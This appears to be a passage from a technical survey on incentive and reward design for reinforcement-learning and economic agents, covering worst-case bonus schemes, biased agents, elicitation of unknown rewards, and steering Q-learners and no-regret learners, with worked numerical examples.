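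| Size of δ | Sites to fund | Guaranteed sum of gains |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 1/6 | 1 and 3 | 75 |
| above 1/6, up to 1/3 | 1 and 2 | 68 |
| above 1/3, up to 4/3 | 3 | 45 |
| above 4/3, up to 5/3 | 2 | 38 |
| above 5/3, up to 2 | 1 | 30 |
| above 2 | none | 0 |

The guaranteed sum falls in steps and doesn't return to the optimistic 83 as δ approaches 0. Gan and colleagues construct a game with Δ = 0 in which the same thing happens. But when Δ is positive, the designer's payoff changes continuously with δ while δ is below Δ.

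Wu and colleagues let the agent randomise, so it can choose a harmful policy part of the time. They prove that, under an optimal scheme with a positive margin, the designer keeps at least (1 − δ/L) · v*, with L defined as before. The margin inequality in the previous section gives another guarantee. If the attacker gives up 0.01, the defender loses at most 0.015 on the attack graph and at most 0.23, more than half her payoff, on the 6 × 6 grid.

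### The cost of computing a worst-case plan

Gan and colleagues study games in which the designer can compute her optimistic strategy in polynomial time. They prove that computing her worst-case strategy is NP-hard, even if she accepts a result up to 1/(2n) below the best.

The proof starts from exact cover, the problem of choosing k sets from a list of three-element sets so that each of 3k elements appears exactly once. In the corresponding game, the designer divides her probability among the sets. If the sets containing some element get a total probability noticeably below 1/k, a response that gives her nothing becomes near-optimal for the agent, so she must cover every element. If she gives a set more than a negligible probability, another response becomes near-optimal that limits her payoff to that probability, so spreading her probability thinly over many sets lowers her payoff. She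 can get a payoff of 1/k only by putting probability 1/k on each set of an exact cover. Otherwise she gets little more than half as much.

The problem is easier when δ is well below Δ, because the mixture from the previous proof is quick to compute and comes within δ/Δ of the best worst-case payoff. For the general case, Gan and colleagues give an exact method that checks every set of responses the agent might consider near-optimal, and an approximate one that searches near strategies whose probabilities are multiples of a fixed fraction. The approximate method scales better in theory, since its running time is only slightly more than polynomial for a fixed accuracy, but the exact method is far better for small games. With ten actions and ten responses, the exact method solves at most about 100,000 linear programs, while the approximate method would have to search around 10^14 strategies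 to reach an accuracy of 0.1.

Neither method applies directly to Markov decision processes, where each of the agent's many policies counts as a separate response. Checking a given set of bonuses is much easier, because the linear program from the previous section finds the most harmful near-optimal response to them.

### Average case or worst case

The designer's choice of model affects how much of her budget she uses for protection. Under the scheme that funds sites 1 and 3 with 0.5 to spare at each, a logistic agent with τ = 0.2 refuses 7.6% of the time at each site and loses 0.025 on average. A hostile agent willing to lose the same amount would refuse only at site 3, where the designer has more to lose, and would do so 15% of the time. Her total gain would then be 68.2, only slightly less than the 69.3 she gets from the logistic agent.

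The difference becomes large when she doesn't know how much the agent will give up. If she knows only that τ is 0.2, the entropy argument limits the agent's loss to 0.2 · log 2, or 0.139. Within that limit, a hostile agent could refuse 83% of the time at site 3, which would reduce the sum to 37.6. With this scheme's sum of 75 as v*, the formula (1 − δ/L) · v* guarantees only 12.6, because it counts a refusal at one site as if the designer lost both.

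Gan and colleagues argue for the worst case because it requires much less knowledge about the agent. Quantal response requires a noise level and assumes that extra money always makes mistakes rarer. Suppose instead that one driver in ten never opens the app and so never sees an offer. Every scheme then loses a tenth of its value. If the other drivers respond rationally and break ties in her favour, sites 2 and 3 are again the best choice, with a sum of 74.7, and the money she spent on a safety margin would be wasted.

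A firm that observes thousands of customers can measure such behaviour well, and it can tolerate individual mistakes as long as the average is good. A defender who faces a single skilled attacker has less data and more reason to expect a harmful choice, so the worst-case model suits her better, provided she has some basis for choosing δ. If she sets δ too high, she gives up valuable sites to protect against mistakes the attacker wouldn't make.

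### Keeping an agent away from forbidden actions

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* applies the worst-case approach to a designer who doesn't need one particular policy. She has a list of admissible actions for each state and wants the agent to avoid the others wherever it actually goes. The agent may follow any deterministic policy whose average reward per step is less than ε below the best, so all such policies have to be admissible. She minimises:

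```
size of the changes in reward  −  λ · agent's performance under the original reward
```

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and λ is the weight the designer puts on performance. If several near-optimal policies remain, she uses the performance of the worst one. The problem has no budget cap, and she can lower rewards as well as raise them.

Lowering some rewards as well as raising others can steer the agent with a much smaller change. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a state where a forbidden action earns it 4 and an admissible one earns 2, and neither affects what happens next. Let ε be 0.1. The admissible action must then earn 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the forbidden reward to 2.9 and raises the admissible one to 3.1, and its size is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.56. A designer who can only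 add bonuses has to raise the admissible reward to 4.2, a change of 2.2.

The division by 0.5 shows why this kind of protection uses so much of the bonus budget in rare states. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in a state, the required difference is 100 instead of 0.2, because even a serious mistake there barely changes the agent's average reward. A designer who can tolerate occasional mistakes in rare states should therefore leave those states out of her requirements.

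When the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can solve the problem efficiently by treating each state separately. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of roughly √(|S| · |A|) of the smallest unless P = NP, even if the designer doesn't care about performance. The difficulty lies in choosing the target, as it does with budgeted bonuses.

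For a designer who enforces a single admissible policy, the paper also derives upper and lower bounds on the lowest achievable sum of the cost of the changes and λ times the performance lost. These bounds can be far apart. Suppose that λ = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, there are 100 state-action pairs, and every policy spends at least 1% of its time in each state it visits. If the best admissible policy earns 1 less per step than the best policy overall, the lowest achievable sum is between 1.05 and 201.

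The practical method is a local search. It begins with the best-performing admissible policy and computes the cost of enforcing it. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, starting with the one that gives up the most reward, and finds the best policy that remains. The search moves to the new policy only if it gives a better combination of cost and performance, so the result can't be worse than the starting policy. It stops when no single change helps, so the result may not be the best possible.

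They tested the local search on three small navigation problems. In one, a goal worth 50 was off limits because someone might tamper with the action that led to it, which left goals worth 10 and 5. Steering the agent to the goal worth 10 gave an objective of 14.96, where lower is better. The local search chose the goal worth 5 and reached 3.82, because much smaller reward bonuses were enough to steer the agent there. On a map with grass the agent was supposed to avoid, the search improved the objective from 9.46 to 7.92, again by choosing a less rewarding goal. On a map with a cliff, it kept the starting policy, which had an objective of 1.59.

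### Agents with a systematic bias

People often give too much weight to the present. A simple model of this bias multiplies all rewards after the current step by a factor β below 1. Yu and Ho consider biased agents in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022), where the designer may be able to change other parts of the environment as well as the rewards.

A bonus scheme that works well despite random mistakes can fail when the agent is even moderately biased toward the present. Suppose the agent at the three sites incurs its cost immediately but receives its bonus later, and it values the later bonus at only β = 0.8 of the full amount. Bonuses of 3.5 and 5.5 at sites 1 and 3 are then worth 2.8 and 4.4 to it, less than its costs of 3 and 5. It refuses every time, and the designer's gains fall from 75 to 0, whereas random mistakes at τ = 0.2 reduced them by less than 8%.

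A designer who knows the bias can plan for it by dividing each cost by 0.8, which gives 3.75, 5 and 6.25. Sites 1 and 2 then cost 8.75 together and are the only pair she can afford, so her best sum is 68. If she can pay the bonuses immediately, the original costs apply.

The timing of bonuses along a path also matters. In the four-path example, a rational agent reaches s5 with either a bonus of 1 on each of the two moves or a single bonus of 2 on the second move. With β = 0.5, the agent at s0 values going left at 5 + 0.5 · 3 = 6.5. Under the split scheme, going right is also worth 5 + 0.5 · 3 = 6.5, so the scheme still works if ties are broken in the designer's favor. Under the single bonus, going right is worth only 4 + 0.5 · 4 = 6, so the agent goes left. The single bonus would have to be 3 to bring the value of going right up to 6.5.

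Paying the gap at each step isn't always enough, however. It works here because s1 and s2 have the same value to the agent. Suppose an agent can take 6 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 5 later. The gap is 1, but with β = 0.5 the agent values the later reward at only 2.5, so the designer has to offer an immediate bonus of 3.5. In an undiscounted deterministic problem with two actions, the amount to add to the gap is:

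```
(1 − β) · ( V*(next state under the target) − V*(next state under the default) )
```

If the target leads to a less valuable state than the default, this amount is negative, and the biased agent needs a smaller bonus than a rational one. The designer therefore needs to know the direction of the bias as well as its size. A larger bonus at every step would work on either kind of agent, but it would use up budget where the bias already helps her.

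## Agents with unknown rewards, and agents that are still learning

A safety margin helps a designer whose estimate of the agent's rewards is slightly wrong, but it does little for one who has no estimate, or whose agent is still learning and may not have noticed the bonuses yet. If she doesn't know the rewards, she can infer them from the agent's responses to a series of offers. If the agent is still learning, she has to account for how it learns. Either way, she makes payments before the agent behaves as she wants, and a budget for a single announced scheme doesn't limit those payments.

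### Finding one unknown cost

Suppose there is one site, and the designer knows only that the agent gives up between 0 and 8 units of reward by complying. The true amount is 5.3. She offers a bonus of 4, the midpoint of the range, and learns from the agent's response which half contains the true amount.

| Round | Bonus offered | Agent's response | Remaining range for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
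| 1 | 4 | refuses | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 6 | complies | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 | refuses | 5 to 6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | complies | 5 to 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.25 | refuses | 5.25 to 5.5 |
| 6 | 5.375 | complies | 5.25 to 5.375 |

After n rounds the range is 8/2^n wide. She pays bonuses in three of the six rounds, for a total of 6 + 5.5 + 5.375 = 16.875, and loses whatever compliance would have earned her in the other three.

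She doesn't always need to know the cost this precisely. If she only wants compliance and can afford 6 every round, she can stop searching after round 2. Whether a lower offer is worth trying depends on how long the arrangement will last. Suppose compliance earns her 45 minus what she pays, and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6. An offer of 5 in round 3 then has an even chance of success. Success saves her 1 in every round from then on, while failure loses her 45 − 6 = 39 once, so the offer is worth making only if more than 39 rounds remain.

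*Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) treats this trade-off as a planning problem for the designer, who wants to minimise expected total cost and has no fixed cap on spending. The agent has fixed, hidden preferences and responds only to the current offer. When it has a single alternative to the target action, a range like those in the table captures everything the designer has learned. Her problem is then a Markov decision process of manageable size, with these ranges as its states. With several alternatives, this reduction is only approximate.

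### Inferring a whole reward function

In 2008 Zhang and Parkes extended the idea to an agent with many states, under the name active indirect elicitation. They decided against asking the agent about its preferences, because a designer who can't give the agent orders can't make it answer questions either, and a person may find it hard to assign a number to each state.

Their designer knows the transition probabilities and observes the agent's policy, but doesn't know its reward R. If the agent follows policy π without bonuses, R must satisfy the condition from inverse reinforcement learning that the designer used earlier to price a target policy. For every action a:

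```
(Pπ − Pa) · (I − γ · Pπ)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0
```

This time she knows π and looks for R. The condition is linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy it form a region with flat sides.

Observation alone can't tell her how large the bonuses must be. An agent with rewards ten times as large behaves in exactly the same way but needs ten times the bonus to change its mind. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer, for whom a discount of five dollars would be too small to matter. The designer therefore has to make offers, and in each round she does the following:

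1. Choose a guess R̂ that agrees with everything the agent has done so far.
2. Find bonuses b within the budget that would make the agent strictly prefer some target policy if R̂ were correct.
3. Offer b and observe the agent's new policy π′.
4. If π′ differs from the target, discard every reward function that π′ contradicts.

For the last step she applies the same condition to π′, with R + b in place of R.

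R̂ can't satisfy this condition, because under R̂ the agent would have followed the target. The bonuses were meant to make the target better by at least ε, so she can also rule out rewards very close to R̂, which would have produced the target too. Each failed offer therefore removes a small cube of possible rewards around the guess. Only finitely many of these cubes fit into a bounded region, so the search must end.

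If the designer wants the agent to follow one particular policy, she stops when it does, or when no remaining reward function would let her induce that policy. If she wants the best policy her budget allows, she may need to keep searching even after correctly predicting the agent's response, because the true rewards might allow something better. So she records the best payoff so far and considers only guesses about the agent's rewards under which she could get at least κ more. When no such guesses remain, the payoff from her best scheme is within κ of the payoff from the best scheme that induces its target policy with a margin of ε.

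### How many rounds the search takes

The number of rounds depends on which guess she picks. The midpoint of a range is its centroid, or centre of mass, and the same choice works in higher dimensions. Any flat cut that removes the centroid of a convex region also removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%. For a single target policy, Zhang and Parkes use this fact to bound the number of rounds by:

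```
|S| · log(Rmax / δ) / log(1 / (1 − 1/e)),   where δ = ε · (1 − γ) / (2γ)
```

Rmax is the largest absolute value a reward can have. With 100 states, Rmax = 1, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,340 rounds. In the paper's simulations of an advertiser who wanted a publisher to arrange its links in a certain way, the search took about 10 rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states.

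The simulations used a faster rule, because computing an exact centroid is extremely hard and even approximating it by random sampling is slow. The designer picks a guess far from the edges of the remaining region and bonuses that would induce the target with a wide margin, so a failed offer rules out a large part of the region. For a single target, she can find both the guess and the bonuses with one linear program.

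When she also has to choose the target, each round requires solving an integer program. Zhang and Parkes tested this version on the example of the child walking home from school, with ten random instances for each problem size. The wide-margin rule needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every size. They also tried three other rules, including one that always chose the guess most favourable to the parents. On the larger instances, all four rules averaged fewer than 15 rounds. The problems had at most 16 states, so the results show that the search can be short, but not how the number of rounds would grow with problem size.

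The logarithmic bound doesn't hold for this version, because the remaining region may not be convex. Suppose there are two sites with unknown costs, the designer's budget is 4, and she would be satisfied with compliance at either site. She has to consider every pair of costs in which at least one is 4 or less. Plotted with one cost on each axis, these pairs form an L-shape, and a cut through its centroid can remove much less than 37% of its area.

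Zhang, Chen and Parkes later gave a general method that also uses halving to search for the designer's best achievable payoff. The designer sets a target payoff, tries to reach it, and raises or lowers the target depending on the result. If the remaining region stays convex, the number of rounds is again logarithmic. With three unknown costs between 0 and 8, a precision of 0.1, and the best payoff located to within 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, the bound is 210 rounds, while the space of possible costs holds more than half a million cubes of side 0.1. The faster search has a slightly weaker guarantee, because its payoff is compared only with schemes that would still work if the agent's costs shifted by twice as much.

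### Payments during the search

Zhang and Parkes cap the expected payment in each round but not the total over all rounds, so the payments in a seven-round search can add up to about seven times the cap even if everything goes to plan.

A single round can also exceed the cap. The designer checks her budget against the policy she expects, but during the search the agent often follows a different one. If she puts a bonus on a state she expects the agent to visit once in ten runs, and the agent visits it in every run, she pays ten times what she planned. In the version where she also chooses the target, the published algorithm can record a scheme that exceeds the cap as the best so far, because it checks only whether her payoff has risen. She should also check that the payment under the agent's actual policy is within the cap. Adding this check doesn't affect the convergence proof, because an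 unexpected response rules out the guess anyway.

A total-bonus budget avoids the problem within each round, since the offers add up to at most B whatever the agent does. If the designer delivers the bonuses, the total across rounds can still grow with each round.

### Agents that mislead on purpose

The search relies on the agent responding honestly to each offer. Suppose the agent loses 3 in reward by complying, and the designer uses the halving method. If the agent accepts the first offer of 4, her later offers fall towards 3 and leave it with almost no profit. If it refuses, she concludes that its loss is above 4 and offers 6. By accepting 6 and refusing anything lower, the agent gives up a profit of 1 in the first round but can make about 3 in every later round. It behaves exactly like an honest agent with a loss just under 6, so she can't detect the deception from its responses.

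Zhang and Parkes mention that the designer can still use a simple rule to teach a strategic agent the target policy, provided the agent is patient enough and the policy is attainable within the budget. Zhang, Chen and Parkes explain that patience helps because an agent that prefers any offer to none is worse off if the designer gives up, so it eventually does what she wants.

The result assumes that she cares only about whether the agent follows one particular policy. She can still pay too much, which matters when several sites share a budget. In the three-site example with a budget of 9, if the agent pretends its cost at site 1 is 5 instead of 3, she can't fund sites 1 and 3 together.

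### Estimates and gradients

Discarding every reward function that contradicts a response is risky if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, because a single mistake can eliminate the true reward function. Later methods use statistical estimates instead. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), the designer sometimes offers random bonuses to learn about the agent. The rest of the time, she calculates the best offer from her current estimates and adds a small amount in case the estimates are slightly off. Each bonus has an upper limit, and she subtracts her payments from her reward, but her total payments have no limit.

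*When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) extends this approach to an agent that doesn't know its own average rewards either. The designer never sees the rewards the agent receives, so she has to infer them from choices the agent makes with incomplete information. The guarantees hold whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.

Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, consider several agents that influence one another. The designer models their preferences with unknown parameters, which she estimates while adjusting the incentives. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, have the designer alternate between offers that test the agent and offers based on her current estimate. They prove that her average shortfall, compared with a designer who knows everything from the start, becomes as small as possible in the long run, though her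 total shortfall can keep growing.

A designer can also improve her bonuses without estimating the agent's rewards. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2025) assume that the agent follows quantal response with a known noise level τ. If the agent complies at a site with probability p, a small increase in the bonus raises p at a rate of p · (1 − p)/τ, which the designer can calculate from τ and how often the agent complies. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the agent complies 20% of the time for a bonus of 4. The rate is 0.32, so raising the bonus to 4.1 raises compliance to about 23%.

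For an agent with many states, they show that a small bonus on one action raises the Q-value of another by the bonus multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent will later collect it. This number depends on the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, and she can estimate it by watching the agent. She then changes the bonuses slightly in the direction that improves her payoff, waits for the agent to respond, and repeats.

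At a single site, she could also calculate the cost directly, using the known noise level. Compliance of 20% at a bonus of 4 implies a cost of 4 + 0.5 · log 4, or about 4.7. If the agent had been rational, she would have learned only that the cost was above 4. In larger problems she can't recover every reward this way, but she may not need to. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same bonuses are optimal for two agents whose rewards differ only by the potential differences of Ng and colleagues.

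Their method finds a local optimum, which can be worse than offering nothing. In their example, the agent chooses between two states, worth 0 and 1 to it. The designer earns 1 if the agent picks the state worth 0. She can put a bonus x on that state, and each unit she offers costs her 1. With τ = 0.1, her payoff has two peaks. The first is at x = 0, where she earns almost nothing and spends nothing, and the second is at about x = 1.21, where she loses about 0.32. A search that starts from any bonus above roughly 0.8 ends at the second peak.

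The method subtracts a penalty for the bonuses from the designer's payoff instead of imposing a fixed budget. After each step, it sets any negative bonuses to zero. At that point, a designer with a total budget of B could move to the nearest bonus scheme whose total is at most B.

### Bonuses the agent has not discovered

So far the agent has responded to an announced offer by working out its best policy. An agent that learns by trial and error may know nothing about a bonus until it collects it. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching s′, the agent updates one entry:

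```
Q(s, a)  ←  (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )
```

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the weight of the newest experience. All other entries don't change. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and that action is to refuse, it never updates its estimate for complying, however large the bonus is.

Learning agents usually try other actions now and then. Suppose an agent has learned that complying costs it 5 and refusing costs nothing, so its estimates are −5 and 0. It tries the apparently worse action on one visit in ten, its learning rate is 0.1, and the process ends after each choice. The bonus then determines how soon it comes to prefer complying:

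| Bonus | Times it must comply first | Expected visits | Bonuses paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 180 | 108 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 51 | 1 | 10 | 51 |

An agent that could plan would comply at once for any of these bonuses. This learner complies sooner if the initial bonus is large, and she gives out less in total. Once it prefers complying, she can gradually lower the bonus to just above 5. She can't remove it, because the agent would learn that complying is no longer the better option. A total-bonus budget of 9 rules out the large initial bonus. A standing offer of 9 works after eight tries, by which time she has given out 72 in bonuses.

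Slow learning also lengthens the search for unknown rewards, because the designer must wait in each round for the agent to settle on a response. If settling takes 180 visits, seven rounds take 1,260 visits.

Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010), in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, include the agent's learning rule in the designer's optimisation. Their designer predicts how each change will alter what the agent has learned so far, and plans a sequence of changes accordingly. She alters the transitions instead of the rewards, much as a parent fits training wheels to a child's bicycle and gradually raises them. She has no fixed budget and minimises a single objective that reflects both the changes and the agent's departures from the target. They argue that changing the transitions can teach some behaviours that rewards can't. Part of the reason may be that earlier work put bonuses on states,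 and such bonuses can't induce some policies, however large they are.

### The number of steps needed to teach a Q-learner

The minimum time such teaching takes depends on what the designer controls. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) count the steps until a Q-learner first follows a target policy in the hardest case. The designer in their setting sees the agent's current estimates and can set each reward to any positive or negative number.

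If she could also choose the agent's actions and move it to any state, she would need one step per state, |S| in total. If the agent chooses its own actions but she still decides where it goes next, she needs |S| · (|A| − 1) steps. This is because the target action may start with the lowest estimate, and on each visit she can either lower one other action's estimate below the target's or, if the agent tries the target, raise the target's estimate above all the others.

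A designer who controls only the rewards faces a much harder task, because the agent has to reach a state before she can teach it anything there. The number of steps can then grow in proportion to:

```
|S| · |A| · H · ( 1 / ((1 − ε) · p) )^D
```

Here H is the length of an episode, ε is the probability that the agent explores, p is the smallest positive transition probability, and D is the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach. The worst case is a long corridor in which any wrong move ends the attempt. Exploration helps the agent discover the right action at the far end, but it also often ends the attempt before the agent gets there. With ε = 0.1 and 20 moves, exploration alone multiplies the number of steps by about 8. If each correct move also succeeds only half the time, the combined factor is about 8.6 million.

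These results bound the time that steering takes, but not the total bonuses required. They also understate the task for a designer who can only add bonuses. Without penalties, she can't push a rival action below its natural value, so an agent that never explores may never try the target. The count ends when the agent first follows the target policy, because the agent then stops learning. If it kept learning, she would have to keep adding bonuses.

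### Paying for as long as the agent learns

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, measure the cost of influencing an agent while it learns. Their designer can raise or lower rewards and change transitions. She doesn't know the learning algorithm, but assumes that it is a good one. They measure this by the agent's regret, the reward it has lost so far compared with the best policy. If the target is the best policy by a margin of ε in average reward per step, the agent can't depart from it often without losing a lot. The expected share of the first T steps on which it departs is at most:

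```
( μ / (ε · T) ) · ( expected regret after T steps + a constant )
```

where μ is at most 1 and depends on how often the agent visits each state. If the regret grows more slowly than T, this share shrinks to zero. A larger margin makes it shrink faster, so a learner gives the designer another reason to pay more than the gap.

The designer's costs depend on which rewards she changes. If she only lowers the rewards of non-target actions, she pays only when the agent departs from the target, so her average cost also falls to zero. If she changes the rewards of the target actions, she pays every time the agent takes one, and her total cost grows in proportion to time.

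For example, suppose an agent loses 5 each time it complies, and it complies on all but 100 of 10,000 choices. A penalty of 5.1 for refusing costs the designer 510 in total. A bonus of 5.1 for complying has the same effect on the agent's preferences but costs 50,490. A designer who can only add bonuses has to pay every time the agent complies, so no fixed cap on total payments will keep such an agent on target forever.

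Rakhsha and colleagues tested both kinds of scheme on simulated environments with four and nine states. When the learning algorithm's exploration died out, the costs behaved as predicted. With a Q-learner that kept exploring at a constant rate, the average cost of the lower-cost scheme levelled off above zero, because each departure added to the designer's cost.

### Steering several learners

When several agents learn together, bonuses can sometimes be phased out without the behaviour changing back. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers players who repeat a game and whose average regret, measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight, falls to zero. The designer wants them to settle on a particular equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. That outcome is stable without bonuses, so the designer needs them only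 to steer the players there.

Even so, no fixed budget is enough for every such group of players. The paper constructs players whose regret after T rounds never exceeds 2√T, but who remain at a worse equilibrium in all but 2B + B² rounds, where B is the designer's total budget. With a budget of 10, she might influence them for only 120 rounds.

If the total can grow, she can succeed with average payments that fall to zero. She compensates each player for choosing the target whenever the others' choices would make the target a bad choice, and adds a small bonus α to break ties. Let ε be the players' combined average regret. A player loses at least α with each departure from the target, so departures can make up at most ε/α of the players' choices. A larger α reduces departures but raises the payments when everyone cooperates. Setting α to √ε balances the two, and the paper proves that the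 average payment and the average distance from the target are then each at most 2√ε.

Suppose two players have payoffs between 0 and 1, and each has regret √T after T rounds. After a million rounds, the average payment is at most 0.09 per round, and the total is at most 89,000. With ten thousand times as many rounds, the bound on the average falls by a factor of ten, while the bound on the total rises by a factor of a thousand. A single agent with a positive gap costs more, because the designer has to pay at least that gap every time the agent complies.

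*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) studies a designer who doesn't know how the agents learn. She assumes that each agent's next policy depends only on its current policy and the rewards. She chooses payments to bring the agents close to the target at a low cost, taking into account her uncertainty about the learning rule. The paper doesn't cap the payments or cover agents whose learning depends on more of their history, and leaves both to future work.

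In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a policy for a Markov decision process while the designer learns a series of contracts that pay the agent according to the observable outcomes of its actions. Earlier work on learning contracts had mostly covered single rounds or made strict assumptions about what the agent could do. The designer's payments reduce her own reward, so she has a reason to keep them small, but she has no fixed budget.
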